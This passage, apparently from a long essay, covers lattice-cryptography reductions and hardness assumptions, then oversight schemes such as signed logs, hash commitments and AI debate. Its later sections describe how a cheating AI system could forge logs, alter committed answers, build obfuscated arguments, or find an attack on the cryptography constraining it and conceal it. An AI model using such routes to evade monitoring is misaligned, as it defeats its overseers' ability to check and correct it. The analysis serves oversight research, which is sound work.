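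The reduction turns lattice vectors into noisy equations. It uses the dual lattice, the set of points whose dot product with every lattice vector is a whole number. In one dimension, the dual of the lattice of multiples of 5 is the set of multiples of 0.2. Suppose the task is to find the dual point nearest to 0.61, which is 0.6 = 3 × 0.2. Multiplying 0.61 by the lattice vector 35 = 7 × 5 gives 21.35, close to 7 × 3 = 21. Modulo 11, this becomes the noisy equation 7s ≈ 10, where s stands for the unknown 3. The lattice vector 20 = 4 × 5 similarly gives 4s ≈ 1. The LWE solver finds s = 3 from these equations.

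The error of 0.35 in the first product is the length of the lattice vector times the target's distance from 0.6. Shorter lattice vectors therefore let the solver handle more distant targets. A quantum step then uses this ability to produce lattice vectors less than half as long as before, provided αp exceeds 2√n. The reduction begins with very long vectors, which are easy to find, and repeats both steps until the vectors are short enough.

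Regev explains that his reduction needs a quantum computer to make use of a solver that finds the lattice point near a given target. An ordinary computer can produce such a target only by choosing a lattice point and adding a small displacement, so the solver just returns the point the computer started with. A quantum computer can use the solver's answer to erase its own record of the point, leaving a superposition from which a Fourier transform extracts short vectors.

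In 2009 Chris Peikert found a reduction that avoids Regev's quantum step. It runs the solver at several distances and observes where the solver stops working, which reveals roughly how long the shortest vector is. But it needs an exponentially large modulus, unless one assumes that a less standard lattice problem is hard. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (2022) puts the approximation factor of Peikert's reduction at about n², compared with about n^1.5 for Regev's.

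### What the reduction is worth

Users need random keys. In the podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), Peikert argues that the reduction shows these keys are not a weak special case, because an attacker who could break them could also solve the worst-case problem. Merkle and Hellman had no such assurance for their knapsack keys. Regev adds that even a successful attack on LWE would be a major discovery, because it would give a quantum algorithm for lattice problems in general. He guesses that no such algorithm exists but concedes that the only evidence is that nobody has found one.

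Regev also proved that telling LWE equations from random ones is as hard as finding the secret. LWE therefore doesn't have the gap between a distinguisher and a key recovery that is important for McEliece's scheme. But the theorem requires a modulus above 2√n, so it doesn't cover noisy equations modulo 2, the kind McEliece's scheme uses. Regev notes that the lack of a proof for those equations might mean they are easier than people believe.

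Neal Koblitz, Alfred Menezes and Daniel Bernstein object that such proofs are often too loose to guarantee anything about keys in use. Suppose a worst-case problem takes 2^128 steps, but the reduction must run the solver 2^60 times. The proof then guarantees only that the solver takes 2^68 steps. A reduction can also increase the dimension, and Peikert gives tenfold growth as an illustration. At that rate, the guarantee for an LWE instance of dimension 1,000 would depend on worst-case lattices of dimension 100, for which computers can already find shortest vectors.

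In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein applies this to the standards. Peikert once told a US National Academies committee that a few thousand dimensions would be enough to make the reduction meaningful for FrodoKEM. A later claim of 1,460 dimensions confused an approximate lattice problem with the exact one. In 2023 Joel Gärtner wrote out a complete proof and tried to minimize the dimension, but according to Bernstein he didn't get it down to anywhere near 10,000. The largest version of ML-KEM has dimension 1,024.

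ML-KEM's errors are also too small for Regev's theorem. For 768 unknowns, the theorem requires αp to exceed 55, so errors would typically be in the tens. ML-KEM-768 uses errors between −2 and 2. Regev's proof therefore supports the general design of LWE encryption but not the security level of ML-KEM.

Loose proofs can also hide real attacks. Bernstein showed that if people send 2^40 ciphertexts to one FrodoKEM-640 key, a large but feasible computation can decrypt one of them. This disproved one of the scheme's official security claims, and its designers revised the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes have collected other attacks that exploit loose proofs. Kyber's documentation calls the proof that connects the scheme to Module-LWE "non-tight" but doesn't quantify the looseness.

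A reduction also supports a hardness assumption only to the extent that the problem it starts from is hard. Bernstein illustrates this with a parody reduction for RSA, from worst-case factoring to factoring random keys. It generates a random key, has the solver factor it, discards the result, and factors the original number with Shor's algorithm. This is a valid quantum reduction, but it gives no evidence that random keys are hard to factor, because quantum computers can factor anyway.

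Ring-LWE is a more serious example. In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved that Ring-LWE is hard if worst-case problems on ideal lattices are hard. Researchers have since found quantum attacks on many ideal lattices. Ring-LWE may still be secure at practical sizes, but the proof is now a poor reason to think so. Module-LWE has a similar reduction from problems on module lattices. If the quantum algorithm of November 2026 is correct, those problems are easier than people assumed, at least for parameters that both the algorithm and the reduction cover.

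Both Bernstein and Peikert have an interest in this dispute. Bernstein designed the elliptic curve Curve25519 and helped design Classic McEliece and a lattice scheme that competed with Kyber, while Peikert helped design FrodoKEM. But they disagree less about the mathematics than about how much it matters. Peikert acknowledges the gaps, and Bernstein does not claim that Regev's theorem is false. The reduction is good evidence that random LWE instances have no hidden weakness as the dimension grows, but cryptographers still have to choose key sizes based on the best known attacks.

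### The closest-vector result of 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a theorem about the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. The approximate version accepts any lattice point within a certain factor of the smallest distance. According to Weisstein's *Closest Vector Problem*, the exact problem has been known to be NP-hard since 1981, and by 2003 researchers had extended this to factors that grow almost as fast as a power of the dimension n. The new theorem proves NP-hardness for a true power, n^(1/400).

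OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the argument to an internal version of its model Astra. The company estimates that finding this result and nine others would cost about $2,000 at its prices for a related model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, and the model also wrote Lean proofs.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a lattice and a target. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the target is close to the lattice; otherwise it is farther away by the stated factor. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (Gao, 2026) explains a later version of this method. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a condition "a or b or c" holds exactly when (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 0. An extra variable u = (1 − a)(1 − b) reduces this to products of two variables. Treating each product as a separate unknown makes the equations linear,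 but it also allows false solutions in which the supposed products don't match any assignment. The proof encodes everything with polynomials so that false solutions have many nonzero entries, which puts them far from the target.

Peikert called the argument elegant and unlike anything he had seen. Others soon improved the factor. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) raised it to n^(1/2 − ε) for any fixed ε > 0, though as of October it was still a preprint. That factor is probably close to the limit. Dorit Aharonov and Regev had shown that, at a constant times √n, there are short proofs both that a target is near the lattice and that it is far away. If the problem were still NP-hard at that factor, every problem in NP would have short proofs that no solution exists, the same unlikely consequence as in Brassard's argument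 about encryption.

The theorem has little bearing on encryption. For n = 1,000, OpenAI's factor is about 1.02 and √n is about 32, but n^1.5, the factor in Regev's reduction, is about 32,000. Lattice encryption therefore relies on problems with factors too large for most theorists to expect NP-hardness. The result also concerns only the worst case, and worst-case hardness did little to protect the keys in knapsack encryption. The proof also produces enormous instances. By Gao's formula, his more compact construction for a factor of N^0.45 turns a Boolean formula with n variables and clauses into a lattice whose dimension N grows roughly as n^485.

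Peikert still finds the result encouraging. Cryptography uses factors between about n and n², while the best polynomial-time algorithms reach only factors close to 2^n. The cryptographic factors are therefore now much nearer to the proven hard range than to the easy one. He calls this "kind of a vibes thing" rather than a formal conclusion.

Later papers moved closer to the problems that encryption uses. In *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every $\ell_p$ Norm with $p>2$*, Hair and Sahai (2026) adapted OpenAI's encoding to the shortest vector problem, but not for ordinary (Euclidean) length. LWE is a random case of bounded distance decoding, in which the target is guaranteed to lie so close to the lattice that only one lattice point can be the answer. In *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding*, Kudria and Luo (2026) proved that bounded distance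 decoding is NP-hard in the worst case, even when the distance is an arbitrarily small fixed fraction of the smallest gap between lattice points. In Regev's scheme, however, the fraction shrinks as the dimension grows, and their proof doesn't cover that case for Euclidean length.

### Falsifiable assumptions

Users can't rely on NP-hardness to decide which new assumption to trust, so cryptographers have proposed criteria for the form an assumption should take. In 2003 Moni Naor asked that assumptions be falsifiable. Roughly, it should be possible to publish a challenge that anyone can solve if the assumption is false, and to check a solution efficiently. The assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable because anyone can check claimed factors by multiplying them.

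Some assumptions about what an attacker "knows" cannot be refuted by solving a published challenge. Suppose an attacker receives g and g^a and must produce a pair c and c^a. The obvious method is to pick an exponent x and raise both numbers to the power x. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is that there is no essentially different method, so for any program that produces such pairs, another program could extract x from its workings. Refuting the assumption would require a program that produces such pairs and a proof that no extracting program exists for that program, which a solved challenge cannot provide.

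Falsifiability alone is a weak requirement. "This encryption scheme is secure" is usually falsifiable, but a security proof based on that assumption would be circular. In their position paper, Goldwasser and Kalai therefore also ask for assumptions that are simple and independent of the scheme. One efficient algorithm should generate the instances and another should check the answers, without referring to the scheme the assumption is meant to support. Researchers can then study the problem without knowing the scheme, and several schemes can rely on it.

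### Multilinear maps, obfuscation and evasive LWE

A pairing can multiply two exponents hidden in group elements. A multilinear map would multiply many, which would let many people agree on a shared key after each published a single message. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi published the first candidate in 2013, and two other designs followed by 2015. By 2016 cryptanalysts had broken the key exchange built on each of the three.

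The candidates hid numbers under noise modulo a large number, but users needed a way to test whether a result represented zero. When it did, the test returned a value too small to wrap around the modulus, so attackers got exact equations in the secret parameters instead of noisy ones. For one candidate, enough of these equations let attackers factor the modulus.

The assumption behind these schemes was falsifiable, which helped people refute it quickly. But it essentially stated that the new encodings were secure, so it did not meet the requirement of independence. Almost nobody had studied the underlying problem before the schemes appeared.

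The most ambitious use of multilinear maps was program obfuscation. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs was the original, as long as both give the same output on every input. The security claim is hard to falsify because anyone who reports a break must show that the two programs agree on every input, and if inputs are n bits long, there may be 2^n of them. The first candidate, from 2013, relied on multilinear maps, and later attacks broke several versions.

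In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai rebuilt obfuscation on four older types of assumption: LWE, a Diffie–Hellman assumption for curves with pairings, the hardness of solving linear equations when a small fraction of them are wrong, and the security of a very simple pseudorandom generator. Each is far easier to state and test than the claim that an obfuscator is secure. But the construction is far too slow to use, and Shor's algorithm would break its pairing assumption. Its security also depends on all four assumptions holding. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

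Evasive LWE, which Hoeteck Wee and Rotem Tsabary proposed independently in 2022, illustrates the opposite problem. A scheme publishes a matrix B and the noisy product sB + e, where s is secret. It also publishes a matrix K of small numbers for which BK equals some matrix P. Anyone can multiply sB + e by K to get sP + eK, a noisy version of sP. Evasive LWE is the assumption that K is of no other use to an attacker. That is, if noisy versions of sB and sP with fresh errors look random, then sB + e should still look random after K becomes public.

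Designers have used evasive LWE to build kinds of encryption they couldn't get from plain LWE. But the assumption covers a family of ways to generate P, along with any extra information the scheme reveals. The errors in eK also aren't fresh, since they depend on e and K. Since 2022, several teams have constructed cases in which this dependence lets an attacker succeed, mainly when the random choices used to generate P stay secret. These counterexamples are often contrived and don't break every scheme that uses evasive LWE. Researchers responded by proposing narrower versions of the assumption, which has made it harder to tell exactly which version a given scheme needs.

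An assumption can meet the criteria and still be false. The assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute in fields of small characteristic was simple, easy to test and independent of any scheme, and it survived nearly thirty years of attacks before it failed in 2013. The criteria instead help researchers avoid assumptions that only a scheme's designers have studied, or whose failure nobody could recognize.

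### Combining schemes

A hybrid protects users even if one of its assumptions is false. In the usual hybrid for web traffic, both parties run an elliptic-curve key exchange and ML-KEM, then hash the two results into one key, so an attacker needs both results to compute the key. With Curve25519 and ML-KEM-768, the elliptic curve adds only 32 bytes to a 1,184-byte public key. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE together with an elliptic-curve exchange in 2019, so the 2022 attack on SIKE did not expose the traffic recorded from that experiment.

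In June 2026, an Internet Engineering Task Force working group was deciding whether to publish a version of TLS that uses ML-KEM alone. Bernstein opposed it, partly because hybrids also protect against faulty software. By then, Kyber's reference software had needed three rounds of emergency patches because its running time leaked secret information. He also cited a February 2026 paper that claims to save a few bits in attacks on ML-KEM by using its module structure, which has otherwise not helped attackers at practical sizes.

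A large quantum computer, however, would break the elliptic-curve part, leaving the hybrid only as secure as ML-KEM. A hybrid meant to hedge against quantum attacks has to combine two assumptions that both resist them.

The benefit also depends on whether the two assumptions can fail for the same reason. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent.

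Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a discovery that breaks both assumptions. For each still to have a 10 per cent chance of failing overall, it must fail separately in 1/19 of the remaining cases, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.10. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)², or about 5.3 per cent. That is more than five times the 1 per cent chance if failures were independent, although neither assumption has become less reliable. Combining RSA with an elliptic curve has this weakness because Shor's algorithm breaks both. Combining ML-KEM with FrodoKEM has a milder version of it, since a much better general lattice attack would affect both.

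In the 1980s Leonid Levin constructed what is in theory the strongest possible hedge, a function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. Its input is a program M and a string x. The function runs M on x for a number of steps equal to the square of x's length, then outputs M and the result. Suppose an unknown one-way function takes longer, say n^5 steps. Padding its input with enough unused bits makes its running time at most quadratic in the length of the padded input. Some program of fixed length computes this padded function, and a random M begins with that program with a small but fixed probability. Levin's function is therefore hard to invert on at least a fixed fraction of inputs, and applying it to many independent inputs at once gives a function that is hard to invert almost always.

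Anyone can write this function down without knowing which assumption is true, but it is useless in practice. If the shortest suitable program has 1,000 bits, a random M begins with it about once in 2^1,000 tries, so the function would have to process roughly that many inputs at once.

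## Arguments about AI oversight that rest on hardness

Oversight means having people or weaker systems check an AI system's work, which is difficult when the work is too long or complex to check in full. Some proposed solutions protect the overseer with signatures or proofs that are convincing only if the AI system can't solve the hard problem that would let it cheat. In other methods hardness is an obstacle, because a false argument can contain a flaw that nobody can find. A mathematical breakthrough could therefore ruin some methods of oversight and make others easier.

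### Signatures, commitments and proofs of computation

If a monitoring program signs every entry in a log of an AI system's actions, the signatures will later show whether anyone has altered the entries, provided the system can't forge signatures.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a longer text, so the author can't change the text afterwards. To commit to a million answers with a Merkle hash, the author hashes each answer, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this for 20 levels until one value remains. The author can later prove that an answer is on the list by revealing it along with 20 of the hashes.

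Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use such commitments to check calculations that depend on human judgement. One of their examples is a long legal contract that is correct only if an expert would approve every passage, where reading all of it costs too much. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The AI system lists the answers it says the expert would give, and commits to the list.
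2. It supplies a succinct argument, a proof much shorter than the calculation itself, that the stated calculation gives the claimed result when run on the committed answers.
3. The overseer picks a few positions at random, the system reveals those answers, and the expert checks them.

The spot check works only if the calculation is robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong answers can't change the result. If errors in 1 per cent of a million answers can't change the result, a cheating system has to falsify more than 10,000 answers to change it. An expert who checks 500 at random then has less than a 0.7 per cent chance of missing every false one. If one false answer could change the result, the expert would have to check every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for this reason, no such protocol works for every calculation.

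The protocol also needs a hash function for which finding collisions is infeasible in practice. Otherwise the system might prepare a true and a false answer with the same hash, use the false one in the calculation and show the true one to the expert.

This dependence on hardness assumptions is avoidable. Two of the four protocols in the paper have computational soundness, which means they stop a cheating system only if its computing power is limited. The other two have statistical soundness, which holds against unlimited computing power and needs no hardness assumption. These two need more rounds of messages and more work from the overseer, and both can grow with the size of the calculation. All four protocols show only that the system ran the stated calculation correctly, so the overseer still has to choose the right calculation.

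There is little practical evidence. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a small experiment with a single-prover protocol, using majority votes over partial views of 50 images of handwritten digits. The vote was robust for these images. The paper acknowledges that the overseer could have estimated the majorities by sampling about as many views without the AI system's help.

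### A flaw that neither debater can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. The debaters break a disputed claim into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was false. They called this an obfuscated argument.

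They illustrate it with the question "Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?" RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit challenge number that nobody has publicly factored. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

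At least one claim is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell could factor RSA-2048, because its smaller prime factor is below 2^1,024 and about 1,024 correct choices between two halves of the remaining range would find it. An honest debater who has to guess each time has a chance of about 1 in 2^1,024 of reaching the false step. The debate almost certainly ends with the judge checking a claim that some particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048 and finding it true.

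Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof about the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If nobody finds a mistake, that is some evidence for the proof, whereas failing to find a factor is little evidence that none exists.

They consider their physics examples, which concern icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, harder to dismiss. Honest arguments about such questions were also long. Two of them had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side. If each of 30 steps has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 74 per cent. Long honest arguments can therefore look much like obfuscated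 ones.

The problem also limits what debate can achieve in theory. Debaters with unlimited computing power could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which are roughly those with a written proof short enough to check.

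Hardness can also obstruct direct inspection. Theorists have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a trained model can contain defects that no efficient inspection will detect.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving the opponent an easier task. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

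The prover scores points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and gets more points for larger errors. Before the last round, an error is a mismatch between the estimate for a subclaim and the new estimates for its parts.

In the RSA-2048 example, the prover could divide the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains a prime factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two different primes, and only the smaller one lies below the square root, so exactly one of these claims is false. The estimator knows that one claim is false but not which one. If all ten ranges seem equally likely to contain the factor, it gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, while still giving the overall claim no chance of being true. The prover can't find the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, and the estimate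 will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover then divides that range into ten, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing, and the estimator wins without factoring RSA-2048.

The main theorem generalises this example. For any prover, there is an estimator whose estimates the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The theorem needs no hardness assumption because it only compares the estimator's computing power with the prover's, so it would still hold if somebody found a fast way to factor integers.

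The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round. That term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure, so training would have to find a good estimator in some other way.

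An honest prover can lose under these rules because an estimator can undermine a correct argument by making many estimates slightly too low. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and a review concludes that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If the errors fall at random, each favourable study has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, a single error is enough to invalidate the proof. If that error falls at random, each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1/0.01, or 100.

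The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of five, this is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 but one in a trillion for ρ = 100. The honest side's proof about the primality test is correct but would probably be too delicate for this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate only for questions with noisier evidence.

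The guarantee also depends on several other conditions:

- The honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument.
- The final human judgement is correct.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator has adapted to the prover's strategy.
- The questions come from a fixed distribution, because the guarantee is only an average over them.

Stability affects the protocol's usefulness rather than its safety. Without stability, the protocol may reject a true claim, but the estimator can still defeat a false one on average.

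According to a version of the paper dated July 2026, an earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

### Debates that need no hard problem

One protocol in an earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoids obfuscation by requiring a complete written argument. The first debater writes out every step of a calculation, including the human judgements it depends on. The second repeats the calculation and points to one wrong step. The judge checks only that step, so a human has to assess just one step even if the calculation has a million. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 would fail because writing it out would take around 2^1,024 divisions.

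None of the paper's five main theorems needs a cryptographic assumption. The definition of a successful debate requires the honest side to win against opponents with unlimited computing power. Three theorems treat human judgement as fixed, and under them the honest side always wins. The other two allow answers to vary between raters, and under them the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the debate raises that figure.

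Four of the theorems instead use cross-examination, in which participants question separate copies of an AI system that can't communicate with each other. In one protocol, the debaters draw a random number by adding two secret choices. Over an ordinary network, whoever chose second could adjust their number to control the result, unless the first debater had used a commitment. In this protocol, neither copy sees the other's choice. Isolation therefore replaces the hardness assumption that a commitment would require, and the guarantee could fail if the copies found a way to communicate.

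Requiring a complete written argument is the larger drawback. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that reduces the need for complete arguments. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the second either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose the first debater falsely says that two thirds of the relevant papers support a claim, when no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive must then be misdescribed, so picking one of them at random exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4. If it says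 that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the majority, and the second debater wins by pointing this out.

The second debater doesn't have to know where the flaw is. With 99 subclaims per round and a depth of five, an exhaustive search would cover about 9.5 billion claims. If ρ is 4, a random path reaches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions make detection very likely. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does.

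Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Like Shoup's lower bound for discrete logarithms, this result covers only methods that ignore the internal structure of what they query. Li and colleagues show that the robustness condition in Chen and colleagues' proofs is a special case of low sensitivity, so both approaches replace a hardness assumption with redundancy in the evidence.

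Some recent work on debate keeps computational limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies whether an AI system can convince an overseer without revealing the evidence for its answer. It extends an impossibility result to debates in which the honest opponent is efficient by turning such a debate into an argument with a single prover. Its definition of soundness covers only cheating systems with limited time and a limited number of queries.

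### Four premises

None of these papers lists them together, but an argument that relies on hardness, whether as a protection or as an obstacle, needs four premises:

1. The problem is hard on average, for instances drawn in the relevant way.
2. It is hard for this AI system, with the computing power it has.
3. The oversight task really contains such instances.
4. The problem stays hard for as long as necessary.

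The assumption of hardness failed for knapsack encryption, whose keys were easy instances of subset sum, although subset sum seems hard in general. It also failed for discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic. An overseer who relies on hardness for protection can choose a problem with a better record, such as finding collisions in SHA-256. When hardness is an obstacle to oversight, nobody chooses the problem, so it may have no track record.

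The second premise holds for factoring on existing computers but not on a large quantum computer. HAWK survived two years of human review but not 60 hours of work by AI, while full AES has so far withstood similar AI systems. Evidence that people can't solve a problem is therefore not enough to show that an AI can't.

SIKE shows how the third premise can fail. The plain isogeny problem was hard, but the points SIKE published gave attackers an easier problem. Among the oversight examples, the RSA-2048 one contains a hard problem by design. It is less clear whether the physics examples do, because the evidence is that a few human debaters couldn't find the flaws. Nobody has shown that finding them is as hard as a well-studied problem, or that a more capable AI system would also fail.

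The fourth premise is more demanding for some tasks than for others. Users of SHA-1 had 12 years of warning, whereas SIKE was broken less than four weeks after NIST advanced it. A commitment in a debate may need to hold for only a few minutes, until the system reveals its answers. If the overseer has kept a reliable record of the check, a later break doesn't let the system cheat retroactively. A signed log that has to serve as evidence in ten years needs a scheme that stays secure that long, or new signatures before the old scheme is broken.

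An overseer could store an argument that nobody can assess today and have stronger debaters examine it later. This would help only if the overseer could postpone the decision that depends on the argument.

### Which way a broken assumption cuts

The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works. It assumes a practical solution to the problem in question, not just a small improvement.

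| Method or obstacle | Who must be unable to solve the problem? | If the problem turns out to be easy |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on logs | The AI system under oversight | Protection fails: the system can forge entries |
| Hash commitments | The AI system under oversight | Protection fails: the system can change answers after committing |
| Computationally sound proofs | The AI system under oversight | Protection fails: the system can prove false results |
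| Statistically sound proofs | Nobody | No change |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Nobody | No change |
| Obfuscated arguments | The honest debater | Obstacle may shrink: the debater may find the flaw |
| Prover-estimator debate | Nobody | Guarantee unchanged, and honest provers may be able to answer more subclaims |

A new algorithm may not shrink an obstacle, because the dishonest debater can switch to another hard problem. A fast factoring algorithm would settle the RSA-2048 debate but might not help with the one about icebergs. Also, if only the dishonest debater can use the new algorithm, that debater knows where the flaw is and can steer the debate away from it. Two copies of the same model would probably both have the algorithm, unless one received more computing power.

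When a hardness assumption weakens, an overseer who relies on it can often restore the protection with larger keys. But an honest debater gains little if an attack takes 2^90 operations instead of 2^112, because both are far too many for a debate.

### When the AI system is the cryptanalyst

Users of ordinary cryptography hope that friendly researchers will find an attack before an enemy does. When cryptography is meant to constrain an AI system, that system may be the best cryptanalyst available. Anthropic's results on HAWK and lattices came from its own Claude models, and a developer might want to use the same kind of scheme to protect logs of what such models do.

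An AI system that finds an attack may still lack the computing power to run it. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports that the HAWK attack lowers the estimated security of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second would need about ten million years for 2^108 operations, but only 28 days for 2^81. An overseer who limits the system's computing power therefore has some protection even against an attack that only the system knows about, unless that attack needs little computation.

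The lattice papers of November 2026 showed how little outsiders can know about an attack before its discoverers publish it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that RSA was broken. The developer in that case knew what its model had found, but if an AI system found an attack and concealed it, even the developer might not know.

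This possibility is an inference about future systems. In the HAWK work, researchers asked the model to look for attacks and it reported what it found, which is evidence that it can find attacks but not that it would conceal them. Still, an overseer shouldn't rely only on an AI system's assessment of the cryptography that constrains it. A system that intended to cheat could report known weaknesses and leave out a new one. Tests with known weaknesses would not expose this, so the overseer would also need searches by people and by independently trained systems.

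The choice of cryptography can reduce the risk. Aumasson sees no threat to full AES, and considers the model's failure to find a stronger attack on the cipher perhaps more significant than its improved attack on a reduced version. A Merkle commitment needs only a good hash function, so it doesn't depend on lattices or elliptic curves. For signatures, an overseer could use a hybrid that requires valid signatures from two unrelated schemes. Where the extra work is feasible, a statistically sound proof removes the need to guess what the AI system can solve.

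### Tasks that nobody drew at random

A cryptographer chooses how to generate keys and can then study the resulting distribution, but scientific, legal and engineering questions have no such known distribution. Evidence that random 2,048-bit RSA numbers are hard to factor is therefore little help in predicting how often flaws in arguments about a drug or a contract will be hard to find.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the usual theory for a related reason. It argues that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, and that theories of oversight should focus on learning instead. Barnes and Christiano draw a similar distinction between knowledge gained by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate is designed to check the first kind. A model may have learned from many examples to recognise a correct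 answer without having any argument a person could follow. This would be an obstacle for debate even if every problem used in cryptography were easy.

Hard instances can arise even without a chosen distribution. A dishonest debater can decide how to split up an ordinary question, and may be able to introduce hard subclaims that the question didn't contain. In prover-estimator debate, the overall questions come from a fixed distribution, but the prover chooses the subclaims. The protocol allows for this by letting the estimator be uncertain about the subclaims.

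Average guarantees are also a problem because a trained prover that answers 99.5 per cent of questions correctly could still get the rare ones with the most serious consequences wrong. A cryptographer can avoid a small class of weak keys by drawing again, but an overseer can't replace an important question with an easier one. Li and colleagues' worst-case guarantee avoids this problem for claims that have a suitably insensitive argument.

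Overseers could measure how common obfuscation is instead of inferring it from cryptography. They could place known errors in realistic arguments and record how often AI debaters find them as the arguments get longer and the debaters get more computing power. Such tests would estimate how hard it is to find the errors that people thought to include, but a dishonest debater would look for ones that are harder to find.
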